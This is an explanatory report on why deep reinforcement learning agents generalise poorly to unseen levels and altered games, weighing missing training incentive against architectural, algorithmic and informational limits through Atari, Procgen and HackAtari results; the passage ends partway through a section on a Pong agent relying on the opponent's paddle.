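# Why deep reinforcement learning transfers poorly to unseen situations: missing incentive or fundamental limit

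## What deep reinforcement learning is and how transfer is measured

Deep reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training neural networks to make decisions by trial and error. An agent (the program that makes the decisions) acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts its network to earn more reward next time. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that such agents have reached superhuman scores on all the Atari games in the standard research collection. Yet high-scoring agents often lose more than half their score when someone recolours the game or makes an enemy stand still.

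There are two broad explanations for this poor transfer. One is that training never rewarded the agent for coping with anything new, so it never learned to. The other is that the networks, the learning algorithms or the available data limit transfer in a way that better incentives would not fix. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the agents learn from and what counts as transfer.

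### How an agent learns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

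Most algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for slightly less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The discount therefore favours policies that reach their goal quickly.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, which makes it hard to tell the good actions from the bad. The usual remedy is a value function, an estimate of the return still to come from a given state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy. Temporal-difference learning improves this estimate after every step:

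$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the state that followed, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ a small step size. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is slightly better informed because it includes a real reward. If the new estimate is higher than the old one, the update raises the old one.

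With a handful of states, a table could hold all the values. An Atari screen can show far too many different pictures for that, so a neural network with many layers takes the table's place, and this is all that "deep" means. (In a typical setup the network's input is the last four screens, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.) The best-known example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which in 2015 became the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of the Atari games. DQN estimates the value $q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write its training step as

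$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, q(s,a)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\tilde q$ for a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, for stability. The bracket is again a prediction error. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, q(s,a)$ gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so as to raise the estimate. This is gradient descent on the prediction error, repeated many millions of times.

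A second group of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, changes the policy's weights directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Many popular algorithms combine both approaches, training a policy and a value function together.

In both groups, training adjusts the weights only according to rewards from episodes the agent played. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the agent's own policy generates the data on which the network trains. A photo classifier trains on whatever collection its makers assembled, but a game agent's data depends on its actions, so an agent that always turns left gathers no data about what lies to the right.

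### Why a high Atari score is weak evidence of transfer

The Arcade Learning Environment provides some 60 Atari 2600 games for testing agents. Under the protocol that Machado and colleagues proposed as a standard, an agent plays one game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, and its score is its average over the last 100 episodes of training, with no separate test. Older protocols stopped learning before a final evaluation but ran that evaluation on the same game.

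Researchers often call such agents general, which is fair in the sense that the same algorithm with the same settings can learn dozens of games. But it learns each one from scratch, producing a separate network every time. Blüml and colleagues distinguish the goal of one algorithm that works on many tasks from the goal of one trained agent that copes with variations of its task. The standard Atari score measures how well the algorithm learns and does not test a trained agent outside its own game.

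A program called the Brute showed that an agent can score high on Atari games by repeating a memorized sequence of actions. The original games contain no randomness, so the same button presses always lead to the same result. The Brute keeps a tree of the histories it has tried and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to search for a better one. After 50 million frames it averaged 1,432 points on Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's choice. With sticky actions, the Brute scored 148 points and DQN scored 687.

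So DQN does respond to what is on the screen, at least well enough to recover from small disturbances. Sticky actions have since become common practice, and they rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, which is replaying a fixed sequence of actions. But the game's maps, colours, enemies and rules stay the same as in training, and a policy can depend on any of these.

### Levels, contexts and the generalisation gap

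A proper test needs situations that the agent did not train on and a precise way to specify them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides one, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a single environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states.

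A contextual Markov decision process is a family of Markov decision processes. It adds a set of contexts $C$ and a probability distribution over them. At the start of each episode the environment draws a context $c$, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting position, the physics, the rewards and how the screen looks. Only the set of actions is the same across the family. Each context defines one level, which from here on means a single instance of an environment, such as a game map or a simulator setting.

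The survey's running example is Procgen, a widely used suite of simple arcade games. A program builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation), and the seed is the context. The standard procedure is to train an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds and then test it on levels drawn from all seeds. In the Distracting Control Suite, which tests control of simulated bodies, the context is a list of numbers that set properties such as object colours and camera angle.

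The experimenter, then, chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $J(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ over levels drawn from $C$. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no training on the test levels. A policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode as it finds out what kind of level it is in. The standard Atari protocol is a degenerate case of this scheme because it uses the same single context for training and testing, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

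Unseen levels can differ from the training levels in two ways. In an in-distribution test, both sets come from the same generator, as in Procgen, so the unseen levels are new only in their details. In an out-of-distribution test, the unseen levels differ from the training levels in some way that the training levels never differed from one another. The classic example is moving a robot policy from a simulator to a real machine. When the experimenter controls the factors that vary, the tests can be divided more finely. Suppose an agent trains with light objects on slippery floors and with heavy objects on rough floors. A floor more slippery than any in training requires extrapolation. A light object on a rough floor is a new combination of familiar values, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. The agent's training always linked weight to floor, so it included no examples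 of the two varying separately.

### A normalised measure of transfer

A well-known flaw of the gap is that a policy that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, the same as a policy that transfers perfectly, because it does equally badly on the training and test levels. A method can also narrow the gap by lowering the agent's score on the training levels. A gap of 300 points means little unless we know how many points the game offers. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. But raw test scores are misleading too, because in some games a player who does nothing sensible still scores quite well.

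A better measure for the present purpose is the share of what the agent learned that survives the move to new levels. Anything a random agent would have scored anyway comes off both scores first:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{test score} - \text{random agent's score on the test levels}}{\text{training score} - \text{random agent's score on the training levels}}$$

A value of 1 means that the agent kept its whole advantage over random play, 0 means that it kept none, and a negative value means that it played worse than random. Blüml and colleagues report this ratio minus one as "performance change", so a change of −100% means that the agent played no better than random.

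In an invented example, an agent trains on some levels of a coin-collecting game, and experimenters then test it on levels it has never seen. These levels happen to have many coins near the starting point.

| Invented scores | Trained agent | Random agent | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Unseen levels | 640 | 600 | 40 |

Random button-pressing earns 200 points on the training levels and 600 on the unseen levels, so the agent's advantage over random play shrinks from 800 points to 40. Its transfer is therefore 40/800, or 0.05, even though it kept 64% of its raw score. The random agent has to be run on both sets of levels, because using the training baseline of 200 for both would give 440/800, or 0.55, and hide the failure. Blüml and colleagues accordingly measured random play separately on the original and altered games.

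The human-normalised score, common in Atari research, also subtracts the score from random play, but it divides by a human expert's advantage over random play instead of the agent's own. It therefore doesn't measure how much of its advantage an agent keeps in unseen situations. An agent at five times the human level could lose three quarters of its advantage and still rank as superhuman.

The normalised measure also has weaknesses. It becomes erratic when the agent barely beat random play in training, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the only reward comes at the end of a level, an agent that gets nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that never moves. The most serious problem is that the unseen levels may be harder or offer fewer points, in which case even a perfect player would score below 1. One way round this is to train a second agent directly on the test levels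 and see how much it can score there. Another is to change the game in ways that make it no harder for people, as Blüml and colleagues aimed to do with their altered Atari games.

### New states, new levels and new games

Much of the disagreement about whether these agents generalise comes from using one word for three things.

The oldest meaning concerns new states of the same game. No agent visits every possible screen of Space Invaders, so it must act sensibly on screens that don't exactly match any it has seen. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses this meaning to define "base generalisation", which compares the returns that two training methods achieve in the same environment after the same amount of interaction. Agents have some of this ability, since DQN could not have kept its scores under sticky actions without it. But it can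 be shallow. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues put agents into states that differed only slightly from familiar ones but that they could not have reached in training. Their agent for the Atari game Amidar earned large rewards from the usual starting position, but small changes that were not designed to make it fail made it play much worse.

The contextual decision process describes generalisation to new levels of one game, and Procgen measures it. Altered versions of a game also count as new contexts, since a recoloured or slowed-down Pong is still the same game. Failures to generalise in this way go unnoticed without tests on unseen levels. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020), each game had five levels and agents trained on only some of them. Nearly all the agents won close to 100% of their games on the training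 levels, except in the game zelda. The study warns that, without evaluation levels, such results can be very deceptive about how robust a policy is.

Finally, an agent can be tested on new games, where the rules, the goals and the meaning of the buttons may all differ. A network trained only on Pong has learned little that applies to Space Invaders, and its failure there would surprise few people, so the more interesting experiments train on many games first. In *IPR-1* (2025), researchers trained a system that pairs a policy with a learned model of how games behave, using sets of games that grew from tens to several hundred. They then froze the system and tested it on held-out games. Survival time, exploration and task reward all rose with the number of training games, but with diminishing gains. This is good evidence that training on more games helps, but it doesn't show how close play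 on a new game comes to play on a familiar one.

The claim that deep reinforcement learning shows "near-zero transfer" usually refers to agents trained on one level or a few and then tested on new levels, including altered versions of the training game. Even for these agents, the claim is too sweeping. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports significant gains in many transfer scenarios between variants of Atari games, and one of the methods that produced gains was simply reusing a trained policy zero-shot. However, transfer from the default version of a game suffered when several modifications interacted. In CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels, the gap between training and test scores narrows as the number of training levels grows.

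## The two explanations and what each predicts

The incentive explanation starts from the fact that the objective doesn't distinguish between two policies that earn the same return in training, however differently they would behave elsewhere. An agent trained on a single level can therefore do badly on others.

### A tie between memorising and looking

In a hypothetical game, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, three steps from either end. One end has a door worth 1 point, and the other has a pit that ends the episode with no points. The walls are either blue or red. One policy presses "right" three times without using the screen. Another goes right when the walls are blue and left when they are red. A third finds the door on the screen and walks to it.

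| Average return | One level: blue walls, door on the right | Two levels: the same, plus red walls with the door on the left | Four levels: every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "right" three times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow the wall colour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walk to the door | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three policies score 1 on the single level. Discounting doesn't break the tie, because each policy takes three steps. An agent that learns to press "right" three times has therefore fully solved its training task. The red level rules out that policy but not the colour policy, which is also a shortcut. Walking to the door earns more than the alternatives only when colour and door position vary independently.

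Even then, variety doesn't eliminate all ties in training score. If there are a hundred corridors, each with its own wallpaper, a large enough network could store the right direction for every wallpaper and score a perfect 1 in training, the same as a policy that looks for the door. Adding corridors gives that network more to store but doesn't lower its training score. If training produces the door rule anyway, it is because the network learns one rule more easily than a hundred separate facts. So the incentive explanation also depends on an inductive bias, and part of the dispute is about how strong that bias is.

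### What the Brute shows

The Brute is a working example of the memorising policy. Its tree records both screens and actions, but in a game without randomness the screens add no information, so the best path is in effect a list of button presses.

In Machado and colleagues' comparison, the Brute beat DQN on Space Invaders and on Asterix, where it scored 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. It lost on the other three games, badly on Freeway, where it scored 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. On most of those games, then, agents that responded to the screen had no scoring advantage.

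The Brute's collapse under sticky actions is usually cited as evidence that determinism had let it memorise the game, but it also shows that better incentives could not make it stop memorising. Machado and colleagues trained the agents from scratch with sticky actions, so the Brute had both a reason to respond to the screen and 50 million frames of practice. It still scored only 308 points on Asterix, while DQN scored 3,123. The Brute failed because of how it stores what it learns. Each random repeat of an action sends it down a new branch of its tree, where it treats even a familiar screen as new and can't use anything it learned on other branches.

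An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues also describe, points towards a missing incentive instead. It tested HyperNEAT, a method that evolves networks instead of training them by gradient descent, on 61 Atari games. A version that relied on memorisation in the deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust to disturbance, so changing the training conditions was enough to change what the method learned.

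### The case for incentive and practice

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, turned the idea into a rule in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, saying that an agent will cope zero-shot with changes in a feature of its task if and only if that feature varied during training. For example, if an agent has to reach a pyramid and every pyramid in training is yellow, its network can specialise in yellow pyramids without lowering its score. If the pyramids come in many colours, the network needs a computation that works for any colour. Shah adds that the rule isn't literally true and calls it a "first-order main effect".

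The rule would explain why image classifiers generalise better than game agents. A classifier trains on thousands or millions of examples from the same distribution as its test set, whereas a standard Atari agent trains on one level. Shah estimates that decent generalisation in Procgen requires training on 500 to 10,000 levels. By that standard, Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games with about 100 test scenarios, is far too small to use for training.

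Shah's direct evidence is weaker. DeepMind's XLand project varied both the worlds and the goals, and its agents could play unseen games of a similar type. An earlier hide-and-seek project had a single objective and a less varied world, and its agents could not learn new tasks quickly even with further training. But variety was not the only difference between the projects, because XLand's agents also had a special attention module for their goals, and removing it significantly hurt their performance.

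Almost everyone on the other side accepts the "only if" half of "if and only if", that an agent will fail on features that never varied. Shah's predictions of where XLand's agents would fail also rest on this. The incentive explanation needs the "if" half, that varying a feature is enough for an agent to generalize across it.

Irie and Lake (2024) state the view in its most general form in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They describe a "Problem of Incentive and Practice", in which researchers hope for some behaviour that the training objective doesn't measure, so the network is neither rewarded for improving at it nor given opportunities to practise it. In the notation used earlier, training maximises $J(\pi, C_{\text{train}})$ while the researchers care about $J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$.

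Irie and Lake's clearest example is forgetting. A network that learns to classify animals and then written characters tends to forget how to classify the animals, and critics have cited this as a weakness of neural networks since the late 1980s. Irie and Lake point out that the objective during the second task measures only performance on the characters, so forgetting the animals does not worsen the network's score. Researchers have tried adding penalties that protect the older weights, but these are an indirect proxy for remembering and have not fully worked.

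Their remedy is metalearning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning. Each training episode consists of a demonstration sequence $S$, a set of queries $X$ and the correct answers $Y$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$p_\theta(Y \mid S, X)$$

To train against forgetting, $S$ holds examples of one task followed by examples of another, and $X$ holds new items from both, so forgetting the earlier task now lowers the network's score. Irie's group gave the network a memory of fixed size, so it couldn't keep every example and had to learn what to store. It then learned the successive tasks of Split-MNIST, a standard test made from handwritten digits, without catastrophic forgetting, which earlier hand-designed algorithms had failed to do. Lake and Baroni trained a network the same way to understand new combinations of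 familiar words.

This is better evidence than Shah's, because many people had taken the weakness for a basic property of neural networks. The equivalent for a game agent would be to draw a new level for every episode, so that the return measures play on unfamiliar levels. Irie and Lake acknowledge that the remedy has limits, though. It turns the desired behaviour into an in-distribution task, and a network trained to reason in steps on some problems will probably not do so on very different ones. Somebody also has to design the episodes, except perhaps for language models, whose training text already contains many of them.

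### Why variety is expensive for reinforcement learning

Jang (2021), in *Just Ask for Generalization*, argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever model biases. If so, how well a network generalises depends on how fast it can absorb such data. Supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer, does this very well, but reinforcement learning does it badly, for reasons that would remain however varied the levels were.

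A policy-gradient method has no right answers to copy. It must estimate which way to change the weights from the returns of its own episodes, which for a single decision comes to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The average on the right runs over starting situations as well as actions, and the agent can only sample both. Jang estimates that matching the accuracy of one supervised example takes a number of episodes on the order of $H(s_0)\cdot H(a)$. Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, applied to starting situations and to actions. Jang calls the estimate hand-wavy, but its direction is plausible. More varied levels mean a larger $H(s_0)$ and therefore a noisier gradient. The team that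 trained OpenAI's agents for the game Dota needed millions of examples in each batch to bring the noise down.

Methods like DQN have a different problem. They learn from the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Jang cites work in which repeated bootstrapping reduced the network's capacity. If spare capacity is what lets networks generalise, this loss would make them generalise less well.

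Jang would therefore change the learner. The Decision Transformer, for example, trains by supervised learning on records of good and bad play, each labelled with the return that followed. At test time, the user asks it for actions that go with a high return. Jang agrees with the incentive camp that variety is valuable, but shares the limit camp's doubt that standard reinforcement learning can use it.

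### Sutton's two answers

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked why MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Atari and board games, needed separate training for each game. The reason could be that reward carries too little information for an agent to learn more than one thing at a time, Patel suggested, or just that DeepMind had built MuZero that way. Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, attributed it to DeepMind's set-up: "It was not their ambition to have one agent across those games."

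Under the incentive explanation, a MuZero agent can't play several games because nobody trained it to, so its inability is little evidence of what the method could learn.

Sutton thinks we should ask whether learning in one state helps in another, rather than whether learning transfers between games, because a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari are just different states. He said that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well." Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on. If several solutions exist and only some of them generalise, nothing in the algorithm favours those. Where networks do generalise, researchers have tried one representation after another until something worked.

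As in the corridor example, this argument starts with several solutions that fit the training episodes equally well. Irie and Lake would add episodes until the bad solutions no longer fit, whereas Sutton wants a learner that chooses a good solution while several still fit.

When Patel brought up language models that solve olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that the only way to get some of the problems right may be to find something that gets all of them right. In Sutton's view, finding the only available solution doesn't count as generalising. With this reply, Sutton concedes much to the missing-incentive explanation of poor transfer, because a policy that varied training has forced to be general will do well on unseen levels, whether or not we call that generalising.

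By 2026 Sutton had co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed calls continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap". A network that updates all its weights on a single new example damages what it learned before, and companies get round this by pooling large batches of data from many users. Sutton attributes the forgetting to present algorithms, considers it "totally curable", and proposes two changes. Each weight would have its own learned step size, in most cases a tiny one, instead of sharing a single step size $\alpha$ with the whole network. The network would also keep adding units with random weights, and ordinary training would test whether they are useful.

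Irie and Lake blame forgetting on the objective and Sutton blames it on the algorithm, but both remedies use metalearning, which in Sutton's case would set the step sizes. Javed objects that earlier metalearning work relied on a prepared collection of problems, whereas Oak Lab wants an agent to learn from a single stream of experience. Irie and Lake have a working example, though a small one. Their network stores what it newly learns in its memory while its weights stay fixed, whereas Sutton and Javed want the weights to keep changing.

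Sutton and Javed also argue, in their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. However many features designers vary in training, they conclude, a deployed agent will meet others. This seems right for a household robot, but the argument has much less force for Procgen, where one program generates every level.

### Does gradient descent favour solutions that generalise?

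Gradient descent does select among solutions, so the claim that nothing in it does is false if taken literally. In the two-level corridor, a very simple network could take two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is +1 for blue walls and −1 for red, and the second, $x_2$, is +1 for a door on the right and −1 for a door on the left. The network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and should output +1 for "go right" and −1 for "go left". The inputs agree in both training levels, so any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. These include $(0, 1)$, which uses only the door, and $(1, 0)$, which uses only the colour. Starting from zero, gradient descent always ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ because it goes to the solution with the smallest weights, a well-known result for linear networks in supervised learning.

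So gradient descent does have a definite preference among solutions, but it doesn't help here. With red walls and a door on the right, the output is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which favours neither direction. If the colour signal is three times as strong, the weights become $(0.3, 0.1)$, the output for that level is −0.8, and the agent walks into the pit. Sutton's weaker claim, that gradient descent doesn't reliably pick the *right* solution, is better supported.

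*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise well, even without an added penalty on complexity and in networks large enough to fit the data in countless other ways. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent is the cause. One way to test this is to draw random weights repeatedly instead of using gradient descent, keep any network that fits the training data, and measure how well it does on new data. A 2023 study that did this found that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that the architecture is mostly responsible.

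*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) repeated the exercise and found that gradient descent clearly contributes to generalisation. Widening the networks significantly improved the trained ones but not the randomly drawn ones. Adding depth harmed both kinds, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the conflict between the two sets of results. The question is still open, and *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

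*Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. Many were already biased towards simple functions, but this bias came from particular components, such as the common ReLU activation and layer normalisation, and other designs were biased towards complex functions. This partly supports Sutton, since researchers chose those components. It does not support the idea that networks have no useful bias, because the standard components provide one without anyone having to work it out again for each task.

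All this concerns supervised learning or untrained networks. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, put the question to reinforcement learning directly, in a setting simple enough for proofs. The state $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and the controller's job is to bring them all to zero. At each step the state changes according to

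$$x_{h} = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}, \qquad u_{h-1} = K x_{h-1}$$

where $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ is the control, $B$ is its effect, and the matrix $K$ is the policy. Training starts from only a few initial states, so infinitely many choices of $K$ achieve the lowest possible training cost while behaving differently from other starting points. Policy gradient begins at $K = 0$ and picks one of them.

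Which one it picks depends on where the system wanders during training. Suppose that the state stays put when nothing acts on it. Training then never visits any new direction, and Razin and colleagues prove that the controller does nothing at all in the directions it has not visited. It doesn't extrapolate in the slightest. Suppose instead that the system, left alone, carries the state through all $D$ directions in turn. Then the error from unseen starting points, as a share of the error of a controller that doesn't extrapolate, is at most

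$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. With five dimensions and episodes of 20 steps that is about 10%, and with 95 steps it is 0.6%. For randomly generated systems they prove only that the first update brings some improvement on average, but their experiments found extrapolation in non-linear systems with neural networks as well.

The smallest-weights rule from supervised learning would have predicted failure here, since the solution with the smallest weights doesn't extrapolate. Policy gradient avoids this failure because the untrained controller lets the state drift, and each update corrects the controller's behaviour in the states it drifted through. A fully trained controller never needs those corrections on its training levels, but they help it elsewhere. Learning therefore generalised as far as the agent's experience reached. This contradicts Sutton's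 claim, at least in this setting, and supports the "practice" half of Irie and Lake's diagnosis.

### Three kinds of limit

"Fundamental limit" covers at least three different claims, and they call for different remedies.

A limit of *architecture* is a limit on what the network can represent or carry over from one situation to another. The Brute's tree is the extreme case. A policy without memory is a milder case, because it cannot adjust to a level during an episode.

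If the limit is in the *learning algorithm*, a suitable network exists, but training doesn't find it or doesn't keep it. The noisy gradients Jang describes and the forgetting Sutton describes are examples.

A limit of *information* means that the training levels don't determine what the agent should do on the new ones. After training in the two-level corridor, no learner could tell from that experience alone whether to follow the door or the colour. A person would choose the door, but only because they have a lifetime of experience with doors.

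A lack of information is the hardest to distinguish from a missing incentive. Adding the two missing corridors penalises the colour policy and also shows the agent that colour is irrelevant, so an improvement would fit both accounts. The two can be distinguished only if the agent already has the information but its reward doesn't depend on it, for example if it has watched recordings of all four corridors but collected reward in only two.

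### Tests and predictions

The most obvious test is to train the same learner on a larger and more varied set of levels. If missing incentive is the only problem, scores on unseen levels from the same generator should rise until they match the training scores. If the learner is the limit, they should level off below the training scores, or the training scores should themselves drop because the learner can't handle the variety. A second test is to change the learner and keep the levels fixed. This doesn't increase the incentive to generalise, so a large gain would have to come from the new architecture or algorithm.

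Comparisons with people need more care, because a person who copes with a recoloured game has had years of practice with changes of colour. A fair comparison would give the agent similar experience beforehand, or disguise the game so that a person's experience doesn't help. If people still transfer what they learned much better, they probably have a better way of learning.

The predictions below are for pure versions of each view, which hardly anyone holds. Jang combines two of the views, Irie and Lake accept that out-of-distribution generalisation limits their method, and Sutton gave the incentive explanation for MuZero. A mixed result is therefore quite likely, and its size matters as much as its direction.

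| Test | If incentive is missing | If the architecture or algorithm is the limit | If information is the limit | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied levels, same learner | Scores on unseen levels rise to meet training scores | Scores on unseen levels stall, or training scores fall | Scores rise for the features that now vary | Separates incentive from the learner. **Incentive and information agree** |
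| Different learner, same levels | Little change | Large change | Little change, unless the new learner brings in outside knowledge | Separates incentive from the learner. **Incentive and information agree** |
| Features that training never varied | Failure | Failure | Failure | **No: all agree** |
| Equal prior experience for people and agents | Agents transfer about as well as people | People still transfer better | Agents transfer about as well as people | Separates incentive from the learner. **Incentive and information agree** |

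## Check the failure on altered versions of the training game

A simple way to find out what an agent has learned is to change one thing in a game it has mastered and let it play without further training. The most informative changes make the game easier, because difficulty is then unlikely to explain a lower score.

### Amidar and the Atari game modes

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, players move along a grid, earn points the first time they cross each line segment, and have to avoid five enemies. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built an editable copy of the game and trained an improved version of DQN on the ordinary board. In their main example, they marked one of the 88 segments as already crossed before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about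 a tenth of what it had been. In further tests, they marked up to four segments or moved the player's starting position. The agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment.

The altered boards might have been harder, so Witty and colleagues trained separate agents directly on each kind of alteration. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's score on the ordinary board, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so good play was possible in both cases. But agents trained with some enemies removed earned only 14%, so we can conclude little from the original agent's low score on that test.

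The network's estimates of future return were about right on the ordinary board but always too high on unfamiliar boards, where the network predicted good returns even though the agent was earning very little.

When each training episode began with 50 random actions, the agent met more varied situations, and its reward on the altered boards almost doubled. Longer training made it slightly worse at handling alterations. Both results fit the incentive explanation, since the extra training gave the agent practice only on the ordinary board.

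Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used alternative game modes that the original Atari programmers had built in to entertain players. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default modes of four games and tested it on nine other modes. For comparison, they trained a DQN from scratch on each of those nine modes.

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. A DQN agent trained on the default mode scored 31.4 there, but only 15.8 in a mode that looks the same except that some cars change speed. A DQN agent trained on that second mode scored 29.9. In a Space Invaders mode with moving shields, the transferred agent scored 259, against 754 for one trained from scratch. It kept hardly any of its skill in a mode where the aliens were invisible until hit, scoring 179 against 175 for a player that repeats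 the single best action throughout.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent at intervals during training. In two of the three unfamiliar modes, its score rose at first and then fell as the agent specialised increasingly in the default mode. They tried to prevent this with two standard methods, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights. Using both methods raised the score with speed-changing cars from 15.8 to 20.6 but lowered the default score from 31.4 to 25.9. In Breakout, the same methods made transfer worse.

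Several of these modes are harder than the default, with faster traffic or hidden targets. The agents trained from scratch show what DQN could have scored, but a person switching to a harder mode might also have struggled at first.

### HackAtari

HackAtari, built by Blüml and colleagues, is a collection of more than 200 alterations of over 30 games. Most of the alterations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The games' source code is not public, so the team changes numbers in the console's memory while a game runs, which lets them recolour objects, freeze enemies or move things around.

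They tested six agents that play from screen images, using 32 alterations of 17 games. The agents were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO (a widely used policy-gradient method) and IMPALA (which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once). All had trained for 200 million frames on the ordinary games, with sticky actions. Each then played 30 episodes of every version without further training, although C51 was available for only 12 of the games.

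All six agents did significantly worse on the altered games overall. The team also recruited people to play 15 of the games, with one alteration each. IMPALA lost the least of the six agents, but it still lost more than half its advantage over random play on 10 of those 15 games. The human players did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15.

The table gives raw scores for some of these games, with the ordinary version first and the altered version second.

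| Game and alteration | Random play | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | −20.6 → −20.6 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 0 → 0.5 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 1.3 → 1.0 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 0 → 0 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
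| River Raid: shooting restricted | 1,534 → 520 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 244 → 202 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The 10 games include Bowling, where IMPALA's published score is below that of random play even on the ordinary version, so the percentage loss means little. The losses in the other nine games are real, and most are nearly total.

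How much an agent's score drops depends on what changes. PPO's Breakout score collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red, but when all the bricks turned red it scored 413, slightly more than usual. The network receives grey images, so a new colour appears only as a change in brightness. Apparently the agent could handle that change in the bricks but not in the paddle and ball, which it has to track.

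Agents can also score higher when a game is made easier. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000. But PPO's score fell from 29,000 to 4,000.

### How a Pong agent comes to rely on the wrong paddle

Pong is the clearest example of the failure. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score is the agent's points won minus its points lost, from −21 to 21. The agent controls the right paddle. A fixed rule moves the left paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the left paddle's height closely follows the ball's throughout the game.

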